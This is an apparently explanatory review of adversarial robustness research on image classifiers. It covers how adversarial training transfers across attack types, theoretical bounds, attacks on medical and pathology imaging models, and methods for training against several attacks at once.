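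| ℓ∞ training radius | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255 also helps against the other attacks. Beyond 8/255, ℓ∞ robustness keeps improving, but everything else gets worse. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would see steady progress up to 16/255 and miss the decline.

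The best ℓ2-trained network reached a mean score of 50.7, and its gains extended to Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like an ℓ2 attack. Training on both norms at once raised the mean only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues stress that these scores are far below those of the specialist networks, which usually exceed 80. But they are also more than three times the score of an undefended network, so the phrase "little robustness to unforeseen attacks" understates the transfer they measured. However, their attacks aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist.

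Kaufmann and colleagues' revision replaced ℓ1 and Fog with four new attacks. Wood overlays concentric rings like wood grain, Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the picture blocky. The revision reports plain accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its results for ResNet-50 follow.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, radius 5 |
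|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Mean of the eight new kinds of change | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

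Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher mean, but that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the means are 10.4% for ℓ∞ training and 10.2% for ℓ2 training. ℓ2 training likely helps against JPEG attacks because the compressed code describes each patch by its frequencies, and the conversion roughly preserves ℓ2 lengths but not ℓ∞ sizes. ℓ2 training therefore probably already includes many JPEG-like changes. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-100, where their ℓ2-trained network scored 56.6% under JPEG attacks and 41.0% under ℓ2 attacks.

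Human raters, choosing from a list of labels, could still recognise most of the attacked images, so unrecognisable pictures do not explain the low scores. Their majority vote was right for 91.2% of attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. The scores fall so low because the attack optimises the changes, not because of snow or wood grain as such. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same eight changes with random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, compared with 1.6% when the attack optimised them. Adversarial training helped only against the optimised versions. On the random ones, the adversarially trained networks scored 40.6% (ℓ∞) and 43.2% (ℓ2), lower than the ordinary network.

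Transfer was better on CIFAR-10, where ℓ∞ training raised mean accuracy under the benchmark's attacks from 7.4% to 39.8%. A model can also resist unusual changes without resisting ℓ∞ attacks. DINOv2 averaged 27.7% on the eight ImageNet attacks, nearly three times the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's average, although AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to zero. The 27.7% may be too high, since the eight attacks also search with PGD, which overstated DINOv2's robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

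### When transfer is guaranteed

Dai and colleagues formally define an "unforeseen attack". Let S(x) be the set of altered images that training covers for an image x, and T(x) the set available to the attacker. The attack is foreseen if S(x) contains all of T(x), and unforeseen if T(x) contains all of S(x) plus at least one other image.

By this definition, an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 is foreseen for a network trained at 8/255, and so is any new algorithm that stays within 8/255. An attack at 12/255 is unforeseen. An ℓ2 attack of radius 1 is neither foreseen nor unforeseen, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls overlap but neither contains the other. Dai and colleagues therefore let the attacker use either norm, so that T is the union of the two balls. The accuracies they measure cannot rise as the attacker gains options.

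For a foreseen attack, the loss under T can't exceed the loss under S. For an unforeseen one, they bound the difference with a quantity called variation. Split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that reads those numbers. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = E [ max_{x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x)} ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images. The bound is then

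(loss under T) − (loss under S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ how fast the loss can change with that output. The reasoning is short. The worst image in T and the worst image in S both belong to T, so their features are at most the variation apart. The classifier can stretch that distance by at most σ, and the loss by at most ρ. If ρ and σ are both 1 and the variation over T is 0.3, the unforeseen attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.3.

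Nobody can measure the variation over T in this bound without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues add a condition that links it to the variation over S. There must be a non-decreasing "expansion function" s that approaches zero as its input does, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the network could learn. Keeping the features steady over the training attacks then also limits how much they can vary over the unknown ones.

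For linear features and norm balls, they prove that such a function exists and is a straight line. The geometry above gives its slope for a single linear unit on CIFAR-10. The variation grows by a factor of at most 1.74 from ℓ2 training at radius 1 to ℓ∞ attacks at radius 8/255. In the other direction the factor can reach 32, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

The condition fails if a feature can vary over T without varying over S. Suppose training attacks alter only the top half of each picture, but the attacker alters the bottom half as well. A feature that depends only on the bottom half varies over T but not over S, so no expansion function exists. Ordinary training is the extreme case because S contains only the clean image, so no feature varies over it.

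Whether deep networks meet the condition is unknown. Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18s for each training norm. In every comparison between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets, a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. That is encouraging for attacks of another norm or a larger radius, but the condition covers every network that training could produce, and the study measured only some of them. The comparisons also left out bending, where the accuracy of the same paper's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.47% to 4.38%. Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under an unforeseen attack poorly.

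## What did the medical imaging studies behind the claim find?

The conclusion that adversarial training and dual BN need precise knowledge of the attack comes from a study of cancer slides. Dual BN came from an earlier study of X-rays and scans, and three researchers worked on both papers. Neither paper directly tests what a defender must know when an image arrives, but the later one has useful evidence on other algorithms, larger radii and a different type of attack.

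### Dual batch normalisation for X-rays, CT and MRI

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, wanted a network that resists attacks without losing diagnostic accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with one set of normalisation values, and adversarial training with dual BN. The training attacks took ten PGD steps within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. There were three collections of images:

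- 191,027 chest X-rays, labelled for conditions such as pneumonia
- 3,081 slices from 917 MRI scans of knees, labelled by the state of a ligament
- 6,691 image patches from 888 CT scans of lungs, labelled for malignant tumours

Medical studies often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means every diseased image ranks below every healthy one.

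With one set of normalisation values, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUROC on the two small collections, and lowered it less on the X-rays. With dual BN, Han and colleagues found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) give the figures in the preprint of the study, including these:

| Task | Ordinary training | Dual BN |
|---|---|---|
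| CT, malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| MRI, healthy ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| MRI, ruptured ligament | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray, fluid around the lung | 0.912 | 0.931 |
| X-ray, pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray, collapsed lung | 0.865 | 0.791 |

The CT and MRI results are nearly identical, but the X-ray results are less conclusive. The X-ray test set had only 202 images, and a drop of 0.074 for collapsed lungs did not count as significant because the p-value had to be below 0.001. The statistics are also hard to reconcile. For enlarged hearts, the two networks' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, yet the p-value is 0.177.

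It is also unclear how much of the improvement over one-set training comes from the second set. The paper's formula for the one-set network uses only attacked images, but a figure caption describes training on both clean and attacked images. If the formula is right, the dual BN network also had the advantage of training on clean images.

Han and colleagues trained both networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the X-rays. The dual BN network kept getting better at detecting enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lungs as the data increased, but the network with one set of BN layers did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it.

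They then tested the X-ray networks on 22,433 images from a different institution. Dual BN again did better than one-set adversarial training and came close to ordinary training, though slightly worse on three conditions, including enlarged hearts. This is good evidence that the accuracy carries over to other hospitals' images, but these images contained no attacks.

The robustness test used PGD to attack X-rays at several perturbation radii. The ordinary network failed at very small radii, while an adversarially trained network lost little accuracy. Han and colleagues attribute dual BN's accuracy to the clean branch and its robustness to the adversarial branch, but they do not describe how to choose between the branches for a new image. Their results therefore do not show that a deployed classifier would be both accurate and robust.

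### Saliency maps that radiologists could use

Han and colleagues were at least as interested in whether doctors could understand the network. A saliency map colours each pixel by how much a small change there would affect the loss, so it shows the same gradient that PGD follows. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images from each collection on a scale from 0 (the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease) to 5 (they pointed to it unambiguously).

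| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set | Dual BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Most of the improvement on X-rays and CT came from adversarial training, while on MRI most of it came with dual BN. Training against ℓ∞ attacks helps partly because it pushes the gradient towards zero at pixels that matter little. Training with random noise did not have the same effect. In a separate comparison, one radiologist gave maps from networks trained on noisy X-rays scores of 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

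Even the best average, 2.69, lies between a "doubtful" and a "definite partial" match on the rating scale. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps would improve diagnoses.

### Attacks on kidney and stomach cancer slides

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained networks to tell apart three subtypes of kidney cancer and two of stomach cancer. The training slides came from 897 kidney patients and 191 stomach patients, and the test slides came from 249 patients with each cancer at other hospitals. The researchers cut each slide into tiles, picked 100 at random, gave each tile the slide's label, and averaged the tile scores to get the final answer.

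They compared a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and BiT, a ResNet variant with more parameters and pretraining data. The main tests used PGD at ε = 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, and adversarial training on the kidney slides used the largest value. The table gives AUROCs.

| Network | No attack | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
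| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

The 0.000 means that the attack completely reversed the ranking of the stomach slides. It can do this because the attacker knows the correct label and pushes each slide away from it.

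These attacks change the image very little. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is 0.38/255, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is 21 times as large. Saving the altered tile in an ordinary image file would round away most or all of the change, so the attacker would probably have to alter the image after the software had loaded it.

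On the kidney slides, adversarial training almost completely removed the damage from PGD attacks. Dual batch normalisation also gave good protection, but no better than plain adversarial training. Its AUROC without an attack was 0.946. These findings are consistent with the earlier results on photographs.

On the stomach slides, the adversarially trained ResNet's AUROC still fell from 0.754 to 0.595 under the strongest of these attacks. The test used PGD, the same algorithm as in training, presumably with the same radius, so knowing the attack precisely was not enough to protect the model well in this case.

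### Six attacks on the same tiles

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues then ran six attacks on 450 kidney tiles and counted how often each changed the network's prediction. Five search for small changes to pixel values. The sixth, AdvDrop, removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. Its settings of 20, 40 and 60 are on a separate scale and can't be compared with ε. Each table cell gives the success rate before and after adversarial training.

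| Attack | ResNet | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.0015 | 46.0% → 6.4% | 46.0% → 23.3% | 12.9% → 3.6% |
| PGD, 0.0015 | 50.2% → 6.7% | 45.6% → 20.4% | 14.4% → 3.8% |
| Square, 0.0015 | 24.0% → 2.0% | 15.8% → 7.6% | 3.1% → 0.9% |
| FAB, 0.0015 | 44.4% → 6.7% | 56.4% → 39.3% | 12.0% → 3.8% |
| AutoAttack, 0.0015 | 48.7% → 6.9% | 56.9% → 41.6% | 13.3% → 3.8% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 64.2% → 62.0% | 62.0% → 42.7% | 55.1% → 51.3% |
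| PGD, 0.1 | 64.0% → 72.4% | 63.3% → 55.1% | 60.9% → 60.7% |
| Square, 0.1 | 54.9% → 61.6% | 58.0% → 47.6% | 55.8% → 50.9% |
| FAB, 0.1 | 52.0% → 60.9% | 58.0% → 47.6% | 55.1% → 54.0% |
| AutoAttack, 0.1 | 54.9% → 62.0% | 58.0% → 47.6% | 55.8% → 54.2% |
| AdvDrop, 20 | 68.7% → 68.9% | 63.1% → 41.8% | 61.6% → 58.2% |
| AdvDrop, 40 | 67.6% → 75.8% | 68.4% → 50.2% | 45.1% → 63.8% |
| AdvDrop, 60 | 55.8% → 75.8% | 70.0% → 51.6% | 45.1% → 64.4% |

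The first five rows show that the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's algorithm. The ResNet was trained only on PGD, yet at the training radius no other algorithm succeeded on more than 6.9% of tiles. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, succeeded on only 2.0%. BiT is a partial exception, since FAB and AutoAttack still succeeded against it about twice as often as PGD. Since all these attacks search the same perturbation set, a better training attack might close that gap.

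At ε = 0.1 the protection disappears. The success rates against the adversarially trained ResNet are 61% to 72%, and four of the five are higher than before training. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that training made the network more vulnerable. Square, FAB and AutoAttack all succeed on exactly 58.0% of tiles against the ordinary BiT, which suggests a ceiling. These attacks probably skip tiles the network already gets wrong, so they can't succeed on more tiles than it classifies correctly. If so, AutoAttack at ε = 0.1 fools the adversarially trained ResNet on essentially every tile the network classifies correctly. At ε = 0.0015 it succeeds on about 11% of those tiles, compared with about 89% before training.

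The radius clearly matters, but the study has no results between the training radius and 0.1, which is 67 times as large, so it can't show how quickly protection fades. The experiments on photographs suggest that protection declines gradually at neighbouring radii, so a defender would not need to know the radius exactly.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider an attack strength of 0.1 to have little practical relevance because they place it at the threshold of human perception. However, in their own test, in which one doctor looked at three tiles attacked at 50 strengths, the threshold was 0.19 for attacks on ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on the transformer. If those figures are roughly right, an attacker could use changes many times larger than 0.0015 without anyone noticing.

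AdvDrop is the only attack of a different type, and adversarial training had mixed results against it. For ResNet, training made no difference to AdvDrop's success rate at the lowest setting, 20, but raised it by 8 and 20 points at settings 40 and 60. For BiT, training lowered the rate by 18 to 21 points at every setting. For the transformer, it lowered the rate slightly at 20 and raised it by about 19 points at 40 and 60.

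BiT gained the least protection against the five pixel attacks, but it was the only network that consistently gained protection against AdvDrop. Resistance to one type of attack evidently did not predict resistance to the other. These results do not show that training on PGD is useless against every other type of attack, because AdvDrop may have been too strong for any of the networks. Its settings are also hard to interpret, since the highest setting was the least successful against the ordinary ResNet.

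### Where the claim comes from

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the phrase "precise knowledge" in the abstract of both the published study and the preprint, which they posted in March 2022, six months before the journal published the study. In the discussion section, they make the more modest claim that adversarial training and dual BN "do not provide universal mitigation", which the attack table supports well.

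The stronger version of the claim has less evidence. The main text describes no experiment that varies what the defender knows at inference, such as sending attacked slides through dual BN's clean branch or comparing a correct guess about the attack with a wrong one. It does not say which branch classified the slides. It reports dual BN's results only under PGD, and the six-attack table omits the method. For dual BN, the claim is a reasonable inference from how the method works, but the study did not test it.

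For plain adversarial training, "used in the inference" can only mean that the attack at inference should resemble the one in training. Even with that reading, "precise" is too strong, because the ResNet resisted four attack algorithms it was not trained on.

### The case for vision transformers

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend replacing convolutional networks such as ResNet with vision transformers, which they describe as "inherently" robust. Without any adversarial training, the transformer's kidney AUROC fell only to 0.827 under the strongest PGD attack in the main tests, compared with 0.429 for ResNet. They also tested BiT to check whether model size or the amount of pretraining data explained the difference. BiT is larger than ResNet and was pretrained on more data, but it was about as vulnerable.

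They also investigated why the transformer was more robust. Its gradients were smaller, so a small change to the image raised its loss less. In its internal representation, the cancer subtypes formed tighter and more widely separated clusters, which an attack disrupted less. Small gradients can also make a network harder to attack only with methods that use gradients. But Square Attack, which doesn't use them, was also less effective against the transformer, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

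The abstract's claim that transformers are "orders of magnitude" more robust exaggerates the results. At the three small radii, the five pixel attacks succeeded between 3.5 and 10 times as often against the ordinary ResNet as against the transformer. At a radius of 0.1, the two were about equally vulnerable. AdvDrop changed the transformer's prediction on 45% to 62% of tiles, so switching to a transformer does not solve the problem of unfamiliar attack types.

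Adversarial training also removes much of the transformer's advantage. When both models were adversarially trained, the ResNet had a higher AUROC than the transformer on kidney slides at every attack strength in the main tests, but the transformer was ahead on stomach slides at the two higher strengths. A hospital willing to use adversarial training therefore has less reason to choose an architecture for its robustness.

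Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such comparisons are often unfair because the networks differ in size and training method. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, after training both on ImageNet for the same number of epochs. Both classified about 77% of clean images correctly. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows.

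| Training and radius | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.001 | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| Ordinary, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 26.41% | 35.50% |
| Adversarial, 4/255, ResNet with GELU | 35.51% | 35.50% |

At a tiny radius like those in the cancer study, the transformer was only four points ahead, and at 4/255 neither network had any robustness. After adversarial training, the transformer led by nine points when each network used its usual activation function. Transformers normally use GELU, which is smooth, while ResNet uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The gap disappeared when ResNet used GELU too.

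Differences in training also explained why DeiT-S, a transformer, did better than ResNet under an attack that pastes textured patches onto the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet 19.7%, but ResNet reached 52.4% when trained with two of DeiT-S's data augmentations. One of these, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, which resembles the attack.

BiT controls for size and pretraining data but not for the activation function or augmentation, so it does not answer this objection. However, ImageNet results may not hold for cancer slides, where the gap between the ordinary networks was much larger. *AMGAA*, a 2026 paper on attacking vision transformers, still calls it controversial whether transformers are consistently more robust than convolutional networks, and cites an attack on individual patches that may harm transformers more.

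### Pathology foundation models

The field has since moved to transformers, though mainly for reasons other than resistance to attack. Pathology foundation models are large networks, mostly vision transformers, that learn from huge numbers of unlabelled slides. Developers then train a small classifier on the model's output for each diagnostic task. If transformers were inherently resistant to attack, these models should be hard to attack too.

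*THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark for pathology foundation models, includes attacks at ε = 0.0015, the strongest setting in the main tests of the 2022 cancer study. At that setting, three well-known models, UNI, Virchow and CONCH, lost between 41 and 56 percentage points of classification performance. At ε = 0.035, Virchow lost about 75 points and CONCH about 81. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable, but losses this large suggest that these models are not inherently protected against attacks.

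An attacker does not need to tailor the attack to each image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed one noise pattern that they could add to any tile. They used a form of PGD to make the model's output for altered tiles as different as possible from its output for the originals. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 20, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255. That would be about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is below the visibility threshold in the 2022 study.

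On a nine-class test of bowel tissue, the pattern cut the accuracy of UNI2-h, the model Wang and colleagues used to make it, from 97.37% to 12.27%, about the level of guessing. It also cut Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%, although neither model was used to make it. The pattern worked on two convolutional networks as well, lowering their accuracy on one collection from 92.75% to 46.89% and from 83.14% to 20.01%.

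Wang and colleagues tried blurring the tiles as a defence. Blurring removed most of the noise and restored accuracy, but it also removed detail that pathologists need. When the researchers accounted for the blur in calculating the noise pattern, the attack worked again. The first test alone would have made blurring look effective, because the attacker in that test didn't know about the blur.

Besides being vulnerable to attacks, these models can be sensitive to differences between laboratories and scanners, as *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found for all 20 models it tested.

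### Adversarial training in later medical studies

Researchers have continued to develop adversarial training for medical images, often at larger radii. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) describes a method that trains a network to represent tiles from the same slide or patient similarly, even under attack. The method improved robustness at 4/255 and 8/255, about 10 and 21 times the training radius of the 2022 study. Attacks built against other networks reduced performance by about 3% to 4%, compared with 25% to 30% for an earlier training method. The tests do not show whether the protection extends to a different type of attack, such as AdvDrop.

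*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on changing both the norm and the algorithm of an attack. It studies a network that judges whether a small object is visible in a CT scan of a plastic test body. Hospitals could use such a network to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a clear image. The training attacks appear to have been one-step gradient attacks, mixed equally with clean images.

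Balli and colleagues then tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. Its success rate fell from 52% to 7%, with no significant loss in normal performance. One-step attacks almost never succeeded at radii up to about 0.01, but succeeded about 60% of the time near 0.1. The protection therefore carried over better to another norm and algorithm than to a much larger radius. The 7% may be optimistic because Balli and colleagues did not test PGD or AutoAttack, which can defeat networks trained only on one-step attacks.

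## Can training be widened until the attack type no longer matters?

Developers who expect several kinds of attack can train a network on all of them, or on something broad enough to cover attacks not yet invented. Both approaches protect the network against more attacks, but they usually lower its accuracy on clean images or on the attacks it already resisted.

### Training on several known types

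Tramèr and Boneh proposed two losses for training on several perturbation sets at once, the average loss across attack types and the worst-case loss. Both require attacking every training image once with each type of attack. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack raises an image's loss to 2.0, an ℓ2 attack to 1.5 and an ℓ1 attack to 0.4. The network learns from all three altered images if it trains on the average loss, 1.3, but only from the ℓ∞ image if it trains on the worst-case loss, 2.0.

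The worst-case loss is closer to what most defenders want, which is a network that classifies each input correctly under every attack type (accuracy against the union of the attacks). The average loss can be low just because the network handles the easy types well. Training on three types with either loss requires about three times as many attacks as training on one.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that both losses tend to produce lopsided networks, which resist some types well and others badly. Which types suffer can vary from one dataset to the next. One weakness is that each attack searches only its own ball and ignores the extra room that the other balls offer. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, lets a single attack switch between norms:

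1. The program computes the gradient at the current altered image.
2. From that point it takes one step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step concentrates on the values with the steepest gradients.
3. It projects each of the three results back into the ball for its own norm.
4. It keeps the result with the highest loss and starts the next step there.

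The three steps share one gradient, so each extra norm adds little more than a forward pass to check the loss. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1), the method reached 47.0% accuracy against the union, compared with 40.6% for the simpler losses. On MNIST, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1%.

Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method of 2022 takes a network that already resists attacks in one norm and trains it a little further, using a geometric relation between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. A linear unit shows why resisting attacks in those two norms can also protect against a third. An ℓ1 attack lowers the unit's score by ε₁ times its largest absolute weight, and an ℓ∞ attack lowers it by ε∞‖w‖₁. The product of the largest absolute weight and ‖w‖₁ is at least ‖w‖₂², so at least one of the two attacks lowers the score by √(ε₁ε∞) · ‖w‖₂ or more. With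 radii of 12 and 0.03, that is 0.6‖w‖₂. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5‖w‖₂, so it is never the worst of the three. To the extent that a deep network is linear near each image, training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks should protect it against this ℓ2 attack too.

RAMP, a method from 2024, changes both the loss and the weight update. According to Xie and colleagues' paper on TaFD, it uses logit pairing to keep the network's raw class scores similar under different attacks, and gradient projection to combine conflicting weight updates.

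### Why the goals can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist two types of attack at once. Their proof uses pictures with one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is usually +1 for class A and −1 for class B, while each of 10,000 weak clues averages +0.03 for A and −0.03 for B, with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the weak clues gets about 300 for A and −300 for B, with a standard deviation of 100, and is right 99.9% of the time.

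An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can make all the weak clues look like those of the other class, but can hardly change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can reverse the strong clue, but can shift the total of the weak clues by only 2. A picture whose strong clue points to A and whose weak clues point to B could therefore be a picture of A after the ℓ∞ attack or a picture of B after the ℓ1 attack. The two cases look exactly alike, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

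A second theorem gives nearly the same result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts can hide the strong clue among the weak ones, and the guaranteed error approaches 50% as the number of positions where it could be hidden grows.

Results on real photographs are less extreme. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, training on several attack types usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training on each type separately. The results were worse on MNIST, where attacks that did not use gradients cut the accuracy of a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks to 52%. The network had appeared to resist all three types because its gradients were misleading.

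Robustness to the union of attack types also does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines them. Some ℓ∞ noise combined with a slight rotation can do more damage than either attack at full strength. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gives no such advantage against a linear unit, because a half-strength change of each type lowers the score by the average of the two full-strength drops. Mixing these norms also gave no advantage against the CIFAR-10 networks in the same study.

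Xie and colleagues make a more general argument about norm attacks and colour attacks, based on g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small norm attack can exploit all of g. A small colour attack can exploit only the part of g that lies along the "colour directions", the directions in which pixel values move when the tint changes slightly. To a first approximation, a network can resist colour attacks completely only if g has no part along those directions.

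The theorem makes three assumptions. The loss must be smooth enough for a straight-line approximation. For some images, g must reach a minimum size along a direction u that matters for the task. And u must be neither perpendicular to the colour directions nor entirely within them. Removing the colour part of g then makes the shortest possible g longer, which increases the damage from norm attacks.

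Suppose an image has two values, the colour direction is horizontal, u is (3, 4), and the gradient g must satisfy g·u ≥ 20. The shortest such gradient is (2.4, 3.2), with length 4. If g can have no horizontal part, the shortest is (0, 5), with length 5, so a small ℓ2 attack of radius ε adds 5ε to the loss instead of 4ε. With the horizontal part kept, the gradient (2.4, 3.2) has a slope of 2.4 in the colour direction, which a colour attacker can exploit.

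This proves that a conflict exists under the assumptions, but gives little indication of how large it is. A simple colour shift has three settings, one per channel, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If u had no special relation to colour, removing the colour part would typically lengthen the shortest gradient by only about 0.05%. The conflict is large only if the task depends heavily on colour. The theorem also covers only small attacks and leaves out the ℓ∞ norm itself, which the experiments use.

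Those experiments do show severe trade-offs. The table shows results for the ResNet-34s that Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with two norm attacks and five colour attacks, including ACE. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy on any of the seven attacks, which is an upper limit for their union.

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ACE | Worst of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
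| Average loss | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 4.7% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 13.6% |

RAMP was as robust to the ℓ∞ attack as a network trained on that attack alone, but it had almost no resistance to ACE and low clean accuracy. It was designed for combinations of norms, so colour attacks are a harsh test of it. MNG had the opposite weakness.

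The imbalance sometimes reverses. With the same architecture on CIFAR-10, RAMP scored 3.3% under the ℓ∞ attack and 38.4% under ACE. In MobileViT-XS, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer, MNG scored 40.1% under ℓ∞ and 40.0% under ACE on CIFAR-10. A fixed conflict between the two goals would not easily explain such different outcomes. Part of the problem is probably that training favours one goal at the expense of the other, which a better method or network might avoid.

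TaFD avoids some of the conflict by giving groups of attacks their own filters. Going from one group to two raised its average robust accuracy by 3.7 points, and going from two to six added only 2.2 more. Training took 49 minutes with one group and about 82 with seven.

### One network for a range of radii

Different radii of the same norm should conflict less, because training at a large radius also covers the smaller ones. The main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Hou and Liu try to reduce this loss with a Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which takes the expected radius as an extra input. A small added network turns the radius into a scale and a shift for each channel, much as Once-for-All Adversarial Training does with the weight on attacked images. Training samples radii from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0.

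The table compares one TCN with five separate ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each trained at the radius used to test it. The TCN receives the correct radius in every test.

| Radius | Separate networks, PGD | TCN, PGD | Separate networks, AutoAttack | TCN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.09% | 93.85% | 95.09% | 93.85% |
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
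| 4/255 | 65.51% | 66.36% | 56.07% | 54.66% |
| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

Hou and Liu write that the TCN matches or beats the best separate network at every radius, under both PGD and AutoAttack. But in their own AutoAttack results, the TCN does worse from 2/255 upwards. The gap at 8/255 was larger in a wider network, where the TCN scored 24.47% and the best separate network scored 37.51%. The separate networks are also a weak baseline, since the ResNet-18 that Dai and colleagues trained at 8/255 scored 47.47% under AutoAttack at that radius.

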